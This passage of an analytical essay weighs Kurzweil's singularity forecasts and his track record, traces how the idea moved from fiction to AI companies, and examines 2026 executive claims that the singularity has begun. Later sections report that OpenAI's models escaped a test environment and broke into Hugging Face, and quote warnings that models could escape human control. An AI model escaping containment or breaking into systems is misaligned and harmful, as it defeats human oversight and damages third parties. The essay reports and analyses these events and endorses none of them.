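To set a date for the Singularity, Kurzweil compares the computing power the world produces in a year with that of all human brains. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations a second, together perform 10²⁶. He assumes the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
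| Purchases of $1,000 in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Computing power produced in a year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

The higher figures for the early 2030s include specialised chips and the unused capacity of computers on the internet. Kurzweil places the Singularity later, in 2045, when he expects machines to exceed human brains a billionfold. He thinks that matching or somewhat exceeding them in the early 2030s will not expand intelligence profoundly enough.

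The only measurements are past computer prices and annual spending on computers, which was over $100 billion when Kurzweil wrote. The later prices and the trillion dollars of spending are extrapolations, the capacity of the brain is an estimate, and the factor of a billion is a choice. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count as the Singularity. If Kurzweil had chosen a factor of a million instead, the growth from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ in his own figures would put the Singularity six or seven years earlier.

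AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares all existing brains with one year's production of computers, rather than with all existing computers. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

The growth rate matters much more. To get from 10²⁰ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double every eight months, or every five months if it started from 10¹⁷. By his own figures, it has doubled about every 16 months since 2005. If that continues from the 4 × 10¹⁴ of the 2022 Nvidia card, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ in about 2033, which is consistent with his forecast for the early 2030s, but it won't buy 10²⁶ until about 2073. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by only a little over four years.

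If recent trends continue, the world will soon produce enough computing power each year to match Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined, but producing a billion times that much is nearly half a century away. That wait matters less to anyone who thinks the earlier threshold is the important one.

The calculation also assumes that computing power yields intelligence. Kurzweil concludes that the machines of 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, although he has only multiplied numbers of calculations. His own book contains a counterexample. He estimates that the atoms in an ordinary one-kilogram rock change state about 10⁴² times a second, which far exceeds his figure for all human brains combined, yet the rock does no useful computing. Intelligence depends on how the calculations are organised, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not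 sufficient".

His best defence is that the software will already exist by then. If a program can think like a person on 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 10³⁵ would run 10¹⁹ such minds, or a billion for every human being. That would transform the world even if none of them were cleverer than a person. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on the 2029 forecast coming true.

### People who become partly machine

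Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind. Kurzweil thinks people will keep up by merging with them. He expects robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, to travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. They will keep people healthy, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system, let brains communicate directly with each other, and eventually do much of the thinking.

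Kurzweil expects the biological part of a person's intelligence to stay the same while the artificial part doubles every year. If someone's implants started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, they would match it after about ten years and provide about 99.9% of the total after twenty. He expects the artificial part to become the larger part in the 2030s.

This illustrates exponential growth well, but it starts from robots that can travel through the brain and exchange signals with its neurons, which nobody has in 2026. Because the doubling has not begun, it can't be used to predict a date. Linden doubted that nanobots would even have room to move through the brain.

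If the merger worked, it is unclear who would benefit from it. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns, in a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints, that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". People who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Kurzweil considers a person to be a pattern of information. He argues that the particles in his body are replaced within weeks, but the pattern continues. This is a reasonable defense of swapping neurons for equivalent circuits, but not of radical enhancement, which is meant to change the pattern. He could add that children also change gradually into very different adults, but their minds don't grow by a factor of a billion.

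Kurzweil insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will derive from human civilisation and because he thinks the drive to exceed their limits defines humans. This makes his claim true almost by definition. The civilisation would count as human even if every biological person died and the machines carried on, so people who fear that outcome have no reason to find the claim reassuring.

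Kurzweil also predicts that people who remain biological will find superhuman machines to be devoted servants, since looking after them will take only a trivial part of the machines' power. But being able to look after people easily doesn't mean the machines will choose to. Kurzweil expects them to respect their biological heritage, which is a hope about their values that no growth curve supports. He does concede that the Singularity will increase people's power to act on their destructive impulses.

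### Six epochs and a universe that wakes up

Kurzweil places the merger in a history of the universe with six epochs. In each, information takes a new form, and the methods of one epoch create the next:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA stores the instructions for living things.
3. Brains: animals recognise patterns, and humans build models of the world in their heads.
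4. Technology: people put information into hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which is where the Singularity begins.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

The first four epochs summarise the past, and the last two are forecasts. A historian could divide the past in many other ways, and those divisions would suggest different forecasts. The scheme explains what Kurzweil thinks the Singularity is for, but adds no evidence that the Singularity will happen.

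The laws of physics leave room for a great deal of growth in computing power. Kurzweil cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer at that limit would have to turn all its mass into energy, as in a thermonuclear explosion, so Kurzweil also gives a limit of 10⁴² for a computer that stays cool. The Singularity requires only 10²⁶ operations a second for $1,000. Cost, manufacturing and electricity will therefore limit computing long before physics does.

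The sixth epoch faces much tighter physical limits. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread as fast as information can travel, which as far as anyone knows is the speed of light. At that speed it would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and the expansion of the universe has already put most galaxies out of reach. He suggests that a future civilisation might get round the light-speed limit, but calls this highly speculative.

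Kurzweil also infers that humans are probably alone in the universe. He argues that a civilisation begins to spread through space within a few centuries of inventing simple machines, so astronomers should have noticed any civilisation older than ours. The lack of any sighting fits his conclusion, but it fits equally well with the possibility that civilisations do not develop as he describes.

The sixth epoch resembles the end of Asimov's "The Last Question", where all human minds have fused with a computer that outlasts the stars. In both, intelligence that began on Earth comes to govern the universe. But Asimov's computer restarts the universe after ten trillion years, whereas Kurzweil wants intelligence to fill the existing universe and expects the process to begin this century. The resemblance does not show that Asimov influenced Kurzweil, whose history of the idea names von Neumann, Good,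 Vinge, Moravec and two later writers, Damien Broderick and John Smart, but neither Asimov nor Gibson. The childhood reading he credits is the Tom Swift Jr. series, in which a young inventor saves the day with a clever idea in every book.

### Where he parts company with Good and Vinge

Kurzweil quotes both men with approval and accepts Good's feedback loop, but he denies that it will cause a break. He expects the loop to keep the existing curve going once unaided humans are too slow to sustain it. He thinks the change will look like a rupture only to people without enhancements.

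This fits poorly with his own account of machine speed. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, the character Ray says that a machine built like a brain from the circuits of 2004 would think at least a million times faster than a person. If machines reach human level in 2029, such a machine could do the equivalent of 16 million years of human thinking before 2045. The cost would not be prohibitive. A mind that needs 10¹⁶ calculations a second at human speed would need 10²² at a million times the speed, which would cost a billion dollars at the price Kurzweil forecast for about 2020.

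On these assumptions, the Singularity should follow human-level AI within months, as Vinge expected, so Kurzweil's 16-year gap between the two needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is Max More's point that fast minds must still wait for the slower world around them. That is plausible, but the waiting would also slow the cycle of self-improvement that Kurzweil relies on.

Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about the limit on prediction. He ended his first book, in the 1980s, with machines that people could no longer tell from humans, because he found it hard to look beyond that point. By 2005 he thought looking further was difficult but possible. He argues by analogy that physicists can draw conclusions about what happens inside a black hole even though nobody has been in one.

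Physicists can do so because they have tested their theory of gravity on many things outside black holes. No one has a comparable theory of minds. Some of Kurzweil's forecasts for the years after 2045 concern physical quantities that known physics constrains, such as how much a kilogram of matter can compute. But he also forecasts what superhuman machines will care about, which is where Vinge thought prediction would fail.

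### How accurate have his forecasts been?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Kurzweil wrote in the late 1990s, contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. Of 147, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he means that a prediction would come true within a few years, which he considers fair because he had forecast by decade. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu notes that others often repeat this figure, although it is Kurzweil's own claim.

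IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring of his predictions a "difficult and contentious exercise", and his own verdicts show why:

- He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct, partly because people carried phones in their shirt pockets. By that standard, wallets are embedded in trousers.
- He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and counts this as correct because many image sensors had stacked circuits. He also quotes analysts who expected one leading type of such chips to reach only 6% of the market by 2015.
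- He had predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in June 2009, by his account, but by December they were among the most popular phone applications. This looks like a real success.
- He had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. A few existed, which was all he had claimed, so the prediction was easy to satisfy.

The total also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum reports another count by Kurzweil of only 108 predictions, of which he judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together.

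Kurzweil complains, with some justice, that critics choose his worst failures. One critic listed three correct predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. Kurzweil also had earlier successes. In the 1980s, for example, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions instead. They found the predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, which is respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. The predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of them and judged more than half clearly false.

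A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, who had also graded the earlier set, thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. His predictions of translation apps and glasses that caption live speech came true only a few years before 2019, and extending the trends of 1999 would not have predicted them. This is a problem for his law of accelerating returns, because the law is mainly about hardware and he seems to have been most accurate where it helped him least.

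His forecasts around the time of *The Singularity Is Near* show the same pattern, except for raw computing power:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Computers "disappear" by 2010 because they are so small | People still carried laptops and phones |
| A drug lets people eat freely without gaining weight by about 2015 | None did; the popular drugs of the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite |
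| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases and greatly slows ageing in the 2010s | It did neither |
| Tabletop machines build almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s | None existed by 2026 |

The forecast about disappearing computers comes from a 2005 talk that Marcott describes in *Prediction*. It looked only five years ahead, so a long time horizon doesn't explain the error. The forecasts about medicine and manufacturing matter most for the Singularity, because the merger requires machines that can work safely inside a living brain. On this evidence, the artificial intelligence is much more likely to arrive on time than the nanobots.

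### The dates since 2024

Kurzweil has kept to his timetable. According to Penguin's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The description still includes the date 2045. In November 2026, Fortune asked Kurzweil, who now advises the brain-computer interface company Subsense, whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He replied, without giving dates, that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine. "It did not come from Mars," he said, and he called it a way for humans to expand who they are.

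In 1999 a forecast of human-level AI within thirty years seemed extreme, but expert opinion has moved towards it. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was much earlier than the researchers' middle estimate but within the range they considered plausible.

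However, the two forecasts are about slightly different things. A machine could convince a panel of experts that it was human and still be worse than people at plumbing, surgery or running a company. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the Turing test and the researchers' date of 2047 could therefore both be right.

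## How the idea passed between fiction, research and business

The works of Asimov, Gibson and Kurzweil resemble one another, but this does not show that each influenced the next, because several people can have the same idea independently. An earlier date shows only that influence was possible. People's own accounts of what they read are better evidence.

### What the researchers say they read

Of the three writers, Asimov has the strongest testimony to his influence on research. After he died in 1992, Marvin Minsky told the New York Times that he had never stopped thinking about how minds might work since "Runaround" appeared in Astounding in March 1942, when Minsky was 14. Minsky went on to co-found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so Asimov helped to draw a founder of the field into it. That doesn't mean Minsky got the idea of the singularity from him. "Runaround",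 the first story to state all Three Laws, is about a robot that runs in circles because two of them conflict, and no machine in it designs another.

Minsky later became Kurzweil's mentor, after Kurzweil, then a teenager, wrote to him in the early 1960s. Minsky therefore connects Asimov to Kurzweil personally, but there is no evidence that the hypothesis passed from one to the other through him. In his own history of the idea, Kurzweil credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge.

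Right after writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, Good called it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He had evidently met the idea in stories, but he named none, so he could have meant Asimov, Campbell or someone else.

Researchers also influenced fiction. Good and Minsky advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke credits "Minsky and Good" with showing, in the 1980s, how neural networks could be generated automatically. HAL, the ship's computer, kills most of the crew but never tries to build a better computer, so the story includes neural networks and a loss of control but not Good's intelligence explosion.

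Von Neumann's remark may have inspired Vinge, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* says it did, but the evidence is thin. Vinge quoted Ulam's report of the remark in 1993, which doesn't show that he had read it when he first used the word "singularity" in print in 1983. There is stronger evidence of his link with Minsky, who wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of "True Names".

No AI researcher seems to have made a comparable statement about Gibson. His documented influence is on virtual reality. In 1988 John Walker, the founder of the software company Autodesk, proposed a "Cyberpunk Initiative" to build a way into cyberspace, and the company later tried to trademark Gibson's word. These engineers were interested in the matrix that Case enters rather than the AI that escapes into it. Gibson himself is not known to have connected Wintermute with Good or Vinge.

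### From a mailing list to the AI companies

The best-documented route from fiction to the AI industry starts with Vinge. Yudkowsky has written that he committed himself to the Singularity as a teenager, after reading Vinge's note in a 1987 collection of Vinge's stories. In the note, Vinge describes trying to extend a trend in technology while planning a story and finding that he could not predict what would happen after greater-than-human minds arrived.

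By then the idea had a following. The Extropians, a group that formed in California around the magazine Extropy in the late 1980s, wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of human intelligence. One of them, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Many of the people who argued with Vinge in 1998, including Max More, Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, were on the Extropians' email list.

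In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky narrowed the meaning of "Singularitarian" to people who think the Singularity is possible, secular and beneficial, and who work to bring it about. The earlier definition had also covered people who expected a Singularity but dreaded it.

In the same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to bring about the singularity sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he shifted his focus from building powerful AI to making it friendly.

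From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute held an annual Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. Kurzweil spoke at the first, at Stanford. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit and approached Thiel there. He became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted such companies to stop, but he had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding.

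Kurzweil's version reached business through Singularity University, which he founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It gave no degrees. It taught executives and founders to expect exponential change in their industries, which they could do without believing in an intelligence explosion. In 2012 it took over the Singularity Summits, and Kurzweil joined Google. Soon afterwards the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

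Asimov's fiction directly influenced at least one executive. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, posted in 2018 that the *Foundation* series and the Zeroth Law were fundamental to the creation of SpaceX. The Zeroth Law is Asimov's later name for the rule Susan Calvin infers in "The Evitable Conflict", that machines must protect humanity as a whole.

### Prophecy and forecast

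Belief in the Singularity has founders, principles and annual gatherings, so it is easy to compare to a religion. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and called it the rapture for nerds, a name he borrowed from the novelist Ken MacLeod.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the same pattern in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. People feel trapped in a corrupt world, a new world is about to replace it, and the saved will enter the new world in purified bodies. In Kurzweil's books, the ageing body corresponds to the corrupt world, the year 2045 to the arrival of the new one, and the merger with machines to the purified bodies. Geraci wanted to explain the appeal of such books, and he argued that their promises also help researchers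 win money and prestige.

The British philosopher John Gray emphasised the fear of death. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he wrote about Victorian investigators who looked for scientific proof of an afterlife and Bolsheviks who hoped that science would one day defeat death, and he grouped Kurzweil with them. In Gray's view, they all wanted science to do what religion had done before.

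The comparison has since spread to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people in all kinds of intellectual work. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) likens belief in AGI to the faith, found in every age, that a great event will soon divide history into before and after.

Kurzweil had answered the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted at least apparent similarities to religion, but said that he had not been looking for a substitute for it and had reached his views by studying trends for his inventions. He also maintains that his critics rely on a linear intuition about progress while he relies on data. His answer is less convincing because the same book includes a conversation in which he tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion". He may have forecast cheap computers from the trend in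 computing prices, but he didn't derive his prediction that the universe will wake up from that trend.

If the critics are right that Kurzweil longs to live for ever, he would believe in the Singularity whatever the evidence, so his confidence should not persuade anyone. But his motive does not affect the accuracy of his figures for computing power per dollar or the strength of Good's argument. Warnings of nuclear war also feature a sudden end of the world, a minority who see it coming and a call to repent, but nuclear weapons are real. A likeness to religion is a reason to discount testimony and check the evidence more carefully, but it is not a substitute for checking.

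The likeness also varies from author to author. Good offered no immortality and wanted the United Nations to control the machine. Vinge thought the human race might die out. Only Kurzweil's version fits the whole pattern, including renewed bodies and victory over death, so the criticism applies mainly to his.

One part of the charge can be tested. If the hope of rescue drives the forecasts, people should tend to predict the event just within their own expected lifetimes. Kurzweil's date of 2045, when he will be 97, fits that pattern. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such tendency. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or when. That suggests a different weakness, a preference for dates close enough to be exciting but too distant to embarrass anyone soon.

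People's responses when a predicted date passes are a better guide to whether their belief resembles religious prophecy than the structure of the belief is. Vinge said in advance what would show him to be wrong, which prophets seldom do. Kurzweil also gave dates, but he rescued his prediction of computers embedded in clothing by counting a phone in a shirt pocket, much as followers of failed prophecies do.

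### "Past the event horizon"

Some executives went beyond predicting the singularity and announced that it had begun. A claim about the present can be checked immediately if it is definite enough. Altman was the first to make such an announcement. In June 2025, he declared in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started.

The phrase recalls Yudkowsky's name for the limit on prediction, which Altman doesn't claim exists. He forecasts AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots useful in the physical world in 2027, and he expects people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes as before. He describes accelerating change, with the first signs of an intelligence explosion. Scientists tell him that they are two or three times as productive as before. He also says that AI speeds up AI research, and that machines may eventually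 build the robots and data centres that build more machines. He calls the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and notes that it differs from a system rewriting its own code without help.

Altman also describes progress as a single smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This explains well why great changes may feel ordinary to people living through them, but it undermines his opening sentence, because a smooth exponential has no horizon to cross. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, draws the opposite lesson from the same property in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He says that since the curve looks impossibly steep from every point on it, feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are.

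Hassabis was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that the company had debated the line beforehand, and that Hassabis uses the word for "the era that we're in". As evidence, he mentioned AI agents that had started to work, better coding, and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. A month later, in a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, he said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. This is again the idea of accelerating change. The word "foothills" allows for a singularity that takes decades or never arrives, so the statement commits him to little.

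Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had begun, and he said so again on 22 July in reply to a message about recent advances in AI. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The week after his post, Musk added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He didn't say how many things would be enough for a singularity or what would follow, so his posts don't identify any version of the hypothesis.

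Altman dropped his earlier caution on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless, adding that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He gave no new definition. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interprets the remark using the gradual picture in the 2025 essay and points out that every new AI ability could then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. If any progress confirmed the claim, it could not be refuted and would therefore convey little information.

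In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments firm Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been "operating on that basis". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists their figures. New sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, incorporations through one of Stripe's services more than doubled, and the median new customer earned 50% more than its counterpart a year earlier. These numbers are striking for a payments company, but they show a jump in one year, and accelerating change requires the jumps to keep getting bigger.

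### Clark's lecture to the economists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument that the singularity was here. He made the claim to central bankers and finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. In the text he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans find it hard to keep up. His evidence includes proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He stresses that much of this work relies on the same underlying technology, so an improvement in one model can help many sciences at once.

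Clark accepts the objection that ideas get harder to find, but argues that AI can now supply the extra researchers needed. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and a list of discoveries from a single year can't show which is growing faster.

Clark quotes Vinge for support, but Vinge wrote that progress will be much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives" it. In most of Clark's examples, people choose the problem and AI helps to solve it. Clark keeps Vinge's conclusion about speed but leaves out the superhuman mind, so he describes something close to the "normal progress" that Vinge found in von Neumann's remark.

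Clark's economic scenario is much slower than Hanson's or Vinge's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a rise of 43% in four years, or a little over 9% a year. China grew at about that rate for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries, which the United States could not do. At 9%, the economy doubles in about eight years. Hanson's economy of machine minds would double in two years, and Vinge thought the whole transition might take a month or two.

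Even the extreme scenario would therefore be an astonishing boom in a recognisable world, which economists could forecast with existing models. Clark nevertheless quotes Vinge's line that at the singularity "our models must be discarded". According to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, a Polish report on the lecture, he admitted that the growth figure sounds absurd. He judged that AI was still under human control, but that only a few years were left to put safeguards in place. If people can still control AI and model its effects, the singularity, broadly defined, has not yet happened. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the same report. Clark had a financial interest in being believed, as did every other executive discussed here, though his warnings about biological and cyber weapons do not read like advertising.

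His colleague Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which describes what most of these speakers mean and implies less about the future than "the singularity" does.

### The objections

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used Altman's own timetable against him in comments to Business Insider, which Shivam relays in *AI singularity explained*. Altman had said a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell argued that if the machines will not do even that much for almost two years, then neither he nor Altman really believes that they have crossed the threshold. This refutes the claim that an intelligence explosion is under way, but not the weaker claim that progress is speeding up, which Altman could still defend.

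Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the announcements in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), published by the university. In their view, the singularity requires a machine that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and they find that neither condition has been met.

On the first requirement, Riemer and Peter explain that a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the experience. To make it smarter, engineers need another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. This is true, but Good's argument requires only that machines design better successors, as the Universal AC does in "The Last Question", and a machine can do that without altering itself. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection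 is that people start and direct every round of improvement. Axios likewise reports that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

Their second objection is that intelligence has no single scale on which machines could overtake people. An AI system is trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and drafts contracts better than nearly everyone, yet it fails at tasks that any child can do. The question of which is more intelligent therefore "does not compute". This is a fair reply to claims that AI has overtaken humans in general. It doesn't apply to Good's definition, because "surpasses people at every intellectual activity" requires only a separate comparison for each activity, not a common scale. Current systems don't meet this definition because people still do better at some activities.

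Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tries several definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Kurzweil's version requires humans to merge with computers, which has not happened, and nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine. Eighteen months earlier, Marcus had made a bet about ten tasks that an AI equal to the best humans should manage, including writing Oscar-quality film scripts and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two of them. He also cites employers who cut staff because of AI and then quietly hired people again.

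Marcus is least convincing on control. He argues that people still control the technology because they can switch the systems off, and that mainly greed stops them from doing so. But if greed reliably stops them, the switch gives them less control than he suggests. In July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao is making Vinge's argument about competition from inside one of the competing companies. Marcus is right about the Hugging Face attack itself, because a person launched the test, the usual safeguards were off, and OpenAI was able to shut the models down afterwards.

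Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. He meant to deflate the executives' claims, but Kurzweil would agree with him, because the law of accelerating returns starts from the same observation. Crowcroft's remark doesn't settle whether this feedback loop has become stronger.

Bostrom took a middle position. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't go on learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared working with them to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day in the job. He also said that someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon, so people may be unable to tell from the inside when they have entered the singularity. This comparison supports Altman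 less than it seems to, because if crossing the horizon feels like nothing, the calm he describes doesn't show whether we have crossed it.

### November 2026

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Nobody had yet verified the proof, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes a smaller result that two mathematicians did examine, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

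Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. His example is evidence against superintelligence in the full sense. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a machine that could do all of AI research might start one without being able to drive. Similarly, a machine's correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show extraordinary mathematical ability but would not settle whether machines can direct the development of their own successors.

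Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote instead that week that superintelligence "is arriving." He warned that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and escape human control. He objected to any "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to leave its default path. Among the executives, Wang comes closest to the hypothesis as Good and Vinge framed it, and he describes something that has not happened yet.
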